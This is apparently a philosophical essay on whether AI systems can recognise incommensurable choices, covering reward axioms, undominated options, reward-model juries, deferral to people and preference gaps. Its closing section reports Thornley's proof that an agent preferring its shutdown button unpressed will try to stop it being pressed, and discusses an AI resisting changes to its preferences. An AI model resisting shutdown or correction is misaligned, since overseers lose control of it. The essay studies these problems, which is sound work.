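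Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals such a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
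- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event.

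The first axiom rules out incommensurable options, and Bowling and colleagues cite Chang on justice and mercy as an example. Their theorem doesn't show that every sensible goal satisfies the axiom.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals whose values can all be compared and measured on a common scale. Abel and colleagues ask how we could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. Completeness alone wouldn't require a common unit, since we can rank things without one. The unit comes from the axioms about gambles. If breakfast is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the walk and a 70 per cent chance of nothing, it is worth 0.3 of a walk. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers know what they give up when they write a reward function, and stay open to other ways of describing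 goals.

Later work has taken up that suggestion with mixed success. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that completeness fails for organisms because there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. But completeness concerns one agent's preferences, so being unable to rank grass against grasshoppers doesn't show that a grasshopper's preferences are incomplete. The paper adds that organisms only need to do well enough to persist. But that goal sorts outcomes into good enough and not good enough, which is a complete ordering with many ties.

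Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation for goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering of behaviour. Abel and Ho also list other notations, several of which can express goals that the usual kind of reward can't. One puts objectives in strict order of priority, for example by letting a planner consider speed only when two paths are equally safe. That planner wouldn't need weights, but it would rank every pair of paths. A notation can therefore be more expressive than reward and still leave no room for incommensurable options.

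### Why a list of undominated options doesn't help

Software can list the undominated options instead of adding up the objectives. An option is undominated if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of liver transplants in the United States. Sharing donated livers more widely gives sicker patients in every region a better chance of getting one, but longer journeys put the organs at more risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible policies, recorded results such as total deaths and differences in access between regions, and plotted which policies were undominated. They left policymakers to choose among these.

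Wang argues that this is not a way of recognising incommensurability, for two reasons. First, two undominated options can differ enormously in value. If enjoying cake is one of the objectives, preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake are both undominated, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Second, undominated options can be equally good. Someone might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or might find the two bundles incommensurable. Neither bundle dominates the other in either case, so the list of undominated options is the same.

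In the museum example, a rival painting rated 6.9 for beauty and 10 for importance doesn't dominate E, rated 7 and 4, because it is slightly less beautiful. But it is better than E at every admissible weight, and even at 0.8 it scores 7.52 to E's 6.4. A curator who kept E because both paintings were on the list would be turning down a better painting. Relying on the list alone can therefore excuse refusing too many replacements, while using a single score recommends too many.

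Wang calls the general difficulty the Identification Problem. An optimising AI agent can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, or from pairs in which one option is better. Measuring the system's uncertainty doesn't help, because if it gives each of two options a 50 per cent chance, they could be equal or incommensurable, or the system could lack information.

He gives three reasons why this matters:

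- Experts could agree, with complete certainty, that no single weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. A system that can't find the resulting choices hard would then be out of line with them, even though they all agree.
- We might not trust such a system with serious decisions. Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If the student had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him.
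- Developers can't reliably learn people's values from their choices. A person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating, and the record of her choice looks the same in all three cases.

The first and third reasons seem stronger than the second, which concerns our feelings about the system. Wang acknowledges that a difference between people and machines isn't a problem in itself, since nobody expected older computer programs to find choices hard. The first reason also affects a proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* to align AI systems with norms for their roles instead of with people's preferences. Wang replies that such norms can also leave two options incommensurable.

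### Goodman's "hard limit"

Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already used Chang's idea of parity to argue that AI can't and shouldn't resolve some choices. Every machine learning system needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad aspects of a result to one number. Since single numbers can't represent parity, Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve a choice between options on a par.

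Goodman applies the same reasoning to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what a person values by watching her choices and inferring the reward function that guides them. If Chang is right, there may be no such function, because some of the person's reasons don't exist until she commits to an option.

Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. One definition of fairness requires that good candidates of each sex have the same chance of being recommended. Another requires that men and women be recommended at the same rate. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural fairness conditions cannot, in general, all be met at once. He concludes that some definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that leaving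 this to AI would be "unconscionable".

Wang accepts that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but criticises Goodman's route to that conclusion, along with Chang's own writing on AI. Goodman covers only two kinds of machine learning and doesn't discuss language models, though Wang acknowledges that Goodman was writing before ChatGPT. Goodman and Chang don't explain why machines ought to find choices hard when older programs never did. They rely on a theory of what it is to respond to reasons, and Wang thinks no existing AI does that. They also offer no better design. Wang sketches one in which several sets of weights have to agree.

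Wang's point about undominated options helps to show a further gap in the fairness example. When two definitions conflict, satisfying one means giving up some of the other, whether they are on a par, equally good, or one is better. To show parity, Goodman would need something like Raz's test. Suppose a firm finds neither of two programs fairer, and a supplier then slightly improves the first by its own definition. If the firm still finds neither fairer, the programs weren't equally fair to begin with. This result is plausible, but the proof that the definitions conflict doesn't establish it.

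Goodman's conclusion about AI also conflates two claims. Even if no single number represents parity, a program could still pick one of the options. Goodman denies that picking resolves the choice rationally. He also says that once people have committed to a definition of fairness, they can build it into an AI system. His limit on AI therefore concerns who should make the choice, and it allows single-number objectives to be used afterwards.

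### The score as a rule for acting

Engineers can reply that the score is a rule for acting, so it can't be false. Wang reports that a planner's weights are a practical device for making the car drive, and that nobody claims they are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic".

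I think this reply works for the car. It has to do something about the cyclist, and it can either stay behind or overtake if neither is better. Chang would have a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person, but Wang objects that a car that kept handing such choices to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous.

If we accept this reply, however, a higher score no longer shows that a replacement is better. Training also applies the rule to millions of answers, and *Diverging Preferences* warns that a reward model which strongly favours one answer where people disagree will produce chatbots that serve a single perspective. Half the raters liked the blunt comments on the short story, but a chatbot trained on the scores would learn to give the encouraging ones. Someone who picked arbitrarily each time would sometimes have given the blunt ones.

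### Revising the weights

A second reply is that developers can change the weights when the results are bad. Austin Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, partly agrees. He thinks there is no correct weighting of values such as free expression and safety, and that keeping a list of undominated options only postpones the problem, because a system that has to act must still apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. But he argues that a specification becomes a trap only when it stops changing in response to what it governs. One of his reasons is that values can acquire new meanings. "Transparency" might mean giving clear explanations until a system learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

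Revision is clearly useful if the old weights were inadmissible or the old description of a value no longer fits. It is less useful when the old and new weights are both admissible, because the new ones are no more correct, and it can do harm. If the museum revised its weight on beauty from 0.5 to 0.8 between the dealer's two offers, it would swap E for R and then R for the scratched E. A developer who revises an AI system's weights would need to compare the result with what the system had before the first change, as well as with what it has now.

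### Language models that call a choice hard

A current language model, unlike a planner, can write that a choice between law and music is hard and explain what each career offers. Wang accepts this but doesn't think the model finds the choice hard. On his account, it predicts what a decision-maker might write, and has no aim of its own to see Gaudí's buildings or save money when it compares Barcelona with Lisbon. He adds that existing studies haven't shown that language models can identify incommensurable options. The studies modelled on economics assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and the studies of moral dilemmas look for conflicts between values, which can occur even when one option is better.

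For a curator who only wants advice, it may not matter whether the model finds the choice hard in Wang's sense. If it correctly tells her that neither painting is better, she has what she needs. It matters more whether she can rely on the answer, and the model's training gives some reason to doubt that she can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If raters prefer a firm recommendation to "neither is better", the reward model will score firm recommendations higher, and the chatbot will learn to give them.

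Developers could in principle train a model on choices that people have labelled incommensurable. Wang doubts that this is practical, because most people don't distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and a few experts wouldn't be representative. But raters may not need to know the term. In Gerasimou's experiments, subjects could show that they had no preference by paying a small cost to put off a choice, and raters could have the same option.

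Allan McCay, who has written about incommensurability and AI since 2018, proposes that researchers assess how models handle choices between incommensurable options, perhaps with a kind of Turing test. The small improvement test would be a natural basis for this. A researcher could ask a model to choose between two careers, slightly raise the salary of one, and ask again. If the model at first ranks neither career above the other and then recommends the one with the raise, it has treated the original two as equally good.

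The nearest recent evidence is from *DelegationBench* (2026), though it addresses a different question, whether AI agents know when to ask a person before acting. It ran ten models five times on each scenario and compared their decisions with human annotators' labels. The models were no less consistent where the annotators disagreed. They made the same decision all five times in 81 per cent of cases where the annotators had split two to one, and in 78 per cent of unanimous cases.

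This fits the worry that AI systems settle contested choices as firmly as clear ones, but doesn't confirm it. A model that always asks a person first is perfectly consistent, and asking may be the right response to a hard choice. The annotators may also have disagreed because the instructions were unclear. In the seven scenarios where no label had a majority, the models' decisions varied slightly more, but seven scenarios are too few to support a conclusion, according to the benchmark's own analysis.

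## AI systems that can find neither option better

A system that gives every option one number always finds a winner or a tie, so it can't report that neither option is better unless they are equal. Some researchers have proposed designs that can, but they disagree about what a system should do after giving that answer.

Suppose a local history society groups its letters and photographs by the family that donated them. A volunteer suggests regrouping them by subject, and the society asks an AI assistant whether to do it. The society wants an arrangement that preserves context, by showing who kept which papers together, and makes things easy to find. The donor arrangement rates 8 for context and 4 for ease, and the subject arrangement rates 5 and 9. With equal weights, the subject arrangement averages 7 and the donor arrangement 6, so an assistant that used only this score would recommend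 regrouping by subject.

Now suppose that every weight on context from 0.4 to 0.8 is admissible. The subject arrangement leads by 1.8 at a weight of 0.4, but the donor arrangement leads by 1.4 at 0.8. Neither arrangement is better, and the assistant needs a way to report that.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) made an early proposal that AI systems shouldn't pursue completely ordered objectives when the stakes are high. He based this on proofs in population ethics that no complete ordering of possible populations satisfies all of a certain set of strong moral intuitions. A partially ordered objective gives one of four results for any pair of options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or the comparison is open. Eckersley thought that people who compare outcomes for an AI system are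 sometimes torn between objectives they can't trade off, which is different from not knowing the answer or being indifferent.

He also proved that resolving a conflict between principles sometimes requires leaving more than one comparison open. Suppose the society's principles imply that arrangement X is at least as good as Y, that Y is at least as good as Z, and that Z is better than X. No ordering satisfies all three. Leaving only X and Z unranked doesn't help, because the first two rankings imply that X is at least as good as Z. At least two of the three comparisons have to stay open.

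Eckersley considered a second design, in which the system assigns a probability to each comparison. At least one of the three conflicting principles must then have at least a one-in-three chance of being violated. This design represents ignorance of a correct ordering more naturally than it represents incommensurability, and the assistant could still use its probabilities to recommend one of the arrangements.

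### Learning more than one utility function

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a design that learns a partial order from people's choices. A person sees a set of options and may keep more than one. The software then looks for several utility functions, each of which gives every option a number, such that the person rejects an option only when another option scores higher on every function.

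One simulation gave a person two utility functions and offered her two options. The first option scored 9.1 on one function and 8.88 on the other, while the second scored 9.47 and 3.05. Neither option did better on both functions, so she kept both options. The software recovered the two functions from 100 choices among 60 options, closely enough to reproduce her pattern of choice.

The result depends heavily on what the two utility functions represent. If one represents context and the other ease, a rival rated 7.9 and 10 would not rule out the donor arrangement, because the rival is slightly worse for context. Relying on a list of undominated options has this same fault. If the functions are instead the overall scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.8, an arrangement that scores higher on both is better at every admissible weight, and the rival would easily beat the donor arrangement. Since the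 software learns from choices, those of an archivist who would accept the rival without hesitation should teach it something closer to the second pair.

### A jury of reward models

Wang sketches a design that builds in the weights directly. It adapts an analogy from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing incommensurable options to a jury, with each juror holding one permissible ranking. Wang's AI agent contains several reward models that give slightly different weights to the same objectives. The agent prefers an option only if all the models favour it. With five models, the archive would come out like this:

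| Weight on context | Donor arrangement | Subject arrangement | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 7.4 | subject |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | subject |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 | subject |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | donor |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.8 | donor |

Engineers often combine several models by taking a vote, which the subject arrangement would win by three to two. Wang requires unanimity instead, so the assistant reports that neither arrangement is better. The small improvement test requires that a slight improvement to either arrangement leave the models split, and it would. A large enough improvement would end the split.

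The design resembles robust optimisation, which looks for options that perform well over a range of possible weights. But robust optimisation assumes that there is an unknown correct weight, whereas Wang's jury assumes that there is none.

The jury's verdict depends on which weights engineers include. If they had included only weights from 0.4 to 0.6, all the models would have favoured the subject arrangement. The design therefore shows what follows from someone's judgement about which weights are admissible, but doesn't establish that the arrangements are incommensurable. This is still an improvement on hiding that judgement inside a single weight. Wang presents the design as a concept without testing it, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

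Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that machines could easily learn to recognise options on a par. Suppose the society could add an index to the donor arrangement. The plain and indexed versions might both be on a par with the subject arrangement, although the indexed version is better than the plain one. Laitinen and Sahlgren infer that parity can't be calculated from facts about each option separately, so developers would need a huge new dataset about pairs of options. The jury seems to avoid this difficulty, because each model scores each arrangement separately and this pattern appears when we compare the scores. But Chang, who takes parity to be a basic relation, would deny that a collection of complete rankings can capture it.

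### Asking a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for us, and points out that banks' algorithms have long decided who gets a mortgage. She thinks it is too late to confine machines to giving advice, and proposes instead that developers design them to recognise when options are on a par and then bring in a person.

She doesn't think it is enough for a design to allow for uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. In all three cases, she says, the relation between the options permits a machine to flip a coin. Parity never permits this, although an outside consideration, such as saving time, might. If she is right, the society's assistant needs to know *why* neither arrangement is better. A split in Wang's jury doesn't reveal the reason, because it shows only that neither arrangement wins at every weight.

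In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested to Chang that an AI which ignored hard choices would decide badly in those cases but well in most others. Chang compared the AI to well-meaning parents who decide what their child will study, whom she will marry and where she will live. None of these choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted. A person who faces the options herself can commit to one and so give herself a reason for it, which Chang says no machine can do for her.

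This is a good reason for an AI system not to settle someone's career, but it is less persuasive when the choice is about boxes of letters. The society's members might care a great deal how they present their town's history, or they might be glad that someone else had decided. Since the assistant can't be sure which, it should at least ask them once whether they want to hear about such choices.

Asking also has to be worthwhile by the assistant's own objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models this as a game in which the assistant suggests an act to replace the one a person has chosen. The assistant can carry out its suggestion, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may make mistakes. If she does make mistakes and the assistant is certain what she wants, deferring is never its best move, because it only gives her a chance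 to choose wrongly. In 1,000 simulated games, an assistant that learned a single best estimate of her preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

Forced comparisons can make a sensible person look mistaken in this way. Suppose the archivist must choose between the two arrangements several times, and the weight she has in mind varies a little around 0.6. The arrangements tie at 0.625, so she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Each answer is defensible, but an assistant that assumes a single correct score will treat some of them as errors. If it is also certain of that score, it has no reason to consult her. The game addresses this by letting her say that she can't compare the options.

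In the same game, an assistant that is certain of a person's wishes never defers to her if each message carries a penalty, even if she never makes mistakes. A society that wants its assistant to ask therefore shouldn't train it to avoid interruptions, or should at least exempt questions of this kind.

### Flipping a coin

Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and pick one at random. Wang thinks this would be fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student. Choosing at random is quick, takes few resources and may be fairer than the alternatives. It also avoids always sacrificing the same value, which matters when one assistant advises thousands of archives. An assistant with a fixed weight of 0.5 would regroup every collection like this one by subject, whereas one that chose at random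 would leave about half of them as they are.

But unlike a holiday that nobody has booked, a working archive already has an arrangement in use. If the society asked again every month and the assistant flipped a coin each time, volunteers would regroup the boxes about six times a year. The society could avoid this by flipping once and sticking with the result, but after that flip it would be following a rule of keeping what it has. The work of moving the boxes is also a reason against moving them even once, and the assistant should consider it before flipping a coin.

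### Letting the assistant make up its own mind

People can sometimes get out of a hard choice by thinking about what they want until they come to prefer one option. Wang calls this resolving the choice. He argues that AI agents couldn't do it even if they could recognise hard choices, and names this the Resolution Problem.

Engineers could easily make the assistant produce an answer by removing all but one of the jury's models. The assistant would then rank the subject arrangement higher or lower depending on which model they kept. Wang doesn't count this as resolution, because the preference has to emerge from deliberation that changes the agent, as Sartre's student would have remade himself by deciding to join the fight. Some AI systems can modify their own reward models, but they do so under learning rules that people designed for human purposes. Wang takes it as a fact that no known technology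 lets an AI agent revise its ends as freely as a person does, though he says he can't rigorously prove it.

A critic could reply that people didn't choose how they deliberate either, since upbringing and evolution shaped their deliberation. Wang acknowledges such influences but says that human self-revision is not usually subject to another being's authority. This difference is real, but it concerns who controls the process more than what the process can achieve.

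Whether developers should try to solve the problem is a separate question. An assistant that could revise its own objectives might do so in ways its users would hate, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some choices between values themselves. In favor of trying, Wang mentions cases where nobody has time to answer a question and a random choice seems inappropriate. He adds that random choice breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so AI agents will have to resolve hard choices if we ever hold them accountable for those choices. He admits this is a big "if" and gives no final verdict.

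Having the assistant resolve the question would achieve little for the archive, because the society wants to know which arrangement its own reasons support. If the assistant came to care more about context after long reflection, the members could ask why that change should bind them.

### Committing in advance

Perhaps people could commit on the assistant's behalf before it faces the choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren think robots can't create reasons by committing themselves, as people do when they make promises, and that designers can't easily give them this power.

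- If designers program a robot always to choose one option over another, the choice is no longer hard for the robot. It just follows a ranking.
- The commitment creates new hard choices. An assistant told to prefer the donor arrangement to the subject arrangement may still meet a subject arrangement with better labels, and the instruction doesn't settle whether that should win.
- Designers may not be entitled to make the commitment. Nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting has happened, although somebody could rig the voting machine.

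Users have a better claim to decide, but Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a fully autonomous robot's choices are not its users' choices. A robot could phone its user at each hard choice, but it would then be less autonomous.

This seems too pessimistic about standing policies. At its annual meeting, the society could vote to keep the donor arrangement for five years unless a rival is better at every admissible weight. The assistant could apply that policy without committing to anything itself, just as a new volunteer could. The second objection still holds, since no policy anticipates every case, and the assistant will sometimes have to ask the members. But a policy that settles most cases still saves them a good deal of trouble.

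### When every criterion has a veto

Without such a vote, the natural default is to keep what exists. In the game described above, the person keeps the act she had already chosen if the assistant's suggestion isn't better. This keeping rule protects her from a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off, but it has a drawback that grows with the number of ways a proposal can fail.

Suppose the society adopts a change only if it passes all ten independent criteria, and a real improvement passes each one with probability 0.9. The improvement passes all ten with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. With twenty criteria, the probability falls to 12 per cent. For 90 per cent of improvements to pass all ten, each criterion would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

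The society could require fewer votes. The table compares a good change with a worthless one. Each criterion favours the good change with probability 0.9 and the worthless one with probability 0.5.

| Votes needed out of ten | Good change passes | Worthless change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 74% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 93% | 5.5% |

Requiring nine votes out of ten instead of all ten makes sense if the dissenting vote is a measurement error. If a volunteer times how long it takes to find a letter on ten different days, one slow day shouldn't block the new arrangement. But the dissent may come from a value that the other nine criteria don't measure. If nine criteria measure ease and one measures context, the subject arrangement could win nine to one just because the society measured ease nine times.

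The share of changes that pass also depends on the assumption that the ten criteria are independent. It would be 90 per cent if they all ruled out the same changes, and zero if each ruled out a different tenth. Conflicts between values, such as the one between context and ease here, lower it.

Wang's jury doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its members are not independent. With two values, the difference between the arrangements' scores changes steadily with the weight, so a change that scores better at 0.4 and at 0.8 also scores better everywhere in between. Adding models between those weights therefore doesn't make the jury stricter, but widening the range does. The society should first average repeated measurements of the same value, then require agreement only across the admissible weights. Any remaining veto reflects a real disagreement between defensible weightings,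 and the society has no proof that the veto is blocking an improvement.

### Who decides what already exists

The default also depends on what the assistant takes the existing arrangement to be. The boxes may stand in donor order while the society's written policy, adopted last spring, requires subject order. Volunteers may have regrouped a third of the shelves as a trial. The catalogue software may be about to expire, so that leaving it alone means losing it. In each case, whoever describes the situation can influence what the assistant keeps by default.

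In the game, the existing option is the act the person has chosen, such as a customer service worker's decision to give an immediate refund. This is a sensible starting point because it ties the default to a decision rather than to whatever happens to be in place. But it requires that someone made a decision, and an archive may have grown without anyone deciding how to arrange it.

If an assistant can act as well as advise, it might regroup a shelf by mistake, and the keeping rule would protect the mistake the next day. If it can also decide when a trial has become the normal arrangement, it controls the default that was supposed to restrain it. The society can prevent this by recording an approved arrangement and its date, and letting only the members change the record. This isn't neutral, since somebody has to choose the first entry, but the members can see who chose it.

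### Whether the assistant would keep its gaps

So far the assistant has no preference between the two arrangements and leaves that gap open. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with such gaps gain by closing them. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade.

Suppose one member of the committee puts a weight of 0.4 on context and the other 0.8. A contractor offers to regroup the archive by subject and then, if the society wishes, to restore the donor arrangement with an index. The index would raise the donor arrangement's rating for ease from 4 to 5, and both members prefer the indexed version to the plain one. But the second member vetoes the first step, so the society never gets the index. If the two had agreed beforehand to rank the subject arrangement between the two donor arrangements,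 the committee would have ranked all three and taken both steps.

A lottery can make such an agreement attractive even when the members disagree about where they should end up. Suppose the committee currently flips a coin whenever it has no preference. It accepts the first step half the time and, if it does, goes on to the index half the time. It therefore ends up with the plain donor arrangement half the time and with each of the other two a quarter of the time. The members could instead draw lots in advance for a complete ranking, with a one-in-four chance of putting the subject arrangement first and a three-in-four chance of putting the indexed one first and the subject one second. The subject arrangement's chance would stay at a quarter, the indexed one's would rise to three-quarters, and the committee would never end up with the plain one, which both members like less than the indexed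 one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a practical interest in resisting this argument because he hopes to use preference gaps to build AI agents that don't interfere with their own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports his proof that an agent which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that useful agents will often have a preference about whether it is pressed. An agent with a suitable preference gap isn't compelled to give up anything to influence the button.

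Thornley replies that the committee loses the index only because it considers each step in isolation. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires, can accept the regrouping as a step toward the index without ranking the subject arrangement against the plain donor one. On this view, the missing ranking does no harm, so the committee would gain nothing by adding one.

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If the contractor has a 50% chance of offering the index, and the assistant would always take it, then accepting the first step gives the assistant an even chance of ending up with the subject arrangement or the indexed one. The assistant should accept if it prefers this gamble to the plain donor arrangement, but if it has no preference, it does nothing wrong by refusing.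 If it doesn't know the index is possible, it doesn't know what it has missed and has no motive to change its preferences.

Wentworth suspects that small examples like these hide the problem, because an agent in a larger world meets many more opportunities to trade. Thornley's reply also doesn't rule out one version of Wentworth's argument, in which a far-sighted designer or training process might shape a short-sighted assistant that can't plan for itself. Thornley accepts that closing the gap could help in that case, but only if some offers are more common than others.

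Suppose that in half of all cases an improved donor arrangement is available only if the assistant first chooses the subject arrangement, and in the other half an improved subject arrangement is available only if it first chooses the donor arrangement. If the assistant chooses the donor arrangement with probability *p*, it misses an improvement with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, so a fixed preference does not reduce the chance of missing one. If the first kind of case makes up 60 per cent, always choosing the subject arrangement cuts the misses to 40 per cent. But it also changes how often the society ends up with each of two incommensurable kinds of archive, so it is not clearly a gain.

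Thornley's reply seems right that an agent that can plan isn't forced to complete its preferences. But this doesn't show that the agent would keep them incomplete, and Thornley regards that as an unsolved problem. An agent that prefers the donor arrangement has a reason to resist being changed into one that prefers the subject arrangement, since it would then choose what it now thinks worse. An agent with no preference between the two lacks this reason, because it doesn't now think the subject arrangement is worse. Thornley has considered training agents to value their own pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on it.

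The society therefore shouldn't rely on the gap either. The assistant may face no pressure to close it, but an update that taught it to give firmer recommendations might, and the assistant would have no reason of its own to object. A rule that the assistant can't move any boxes without a vote would still apply after such an update, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant prefers. The rule wouldn't protect the quality of the advice, so the members should repeat the small improvement test on the assistant after each update.
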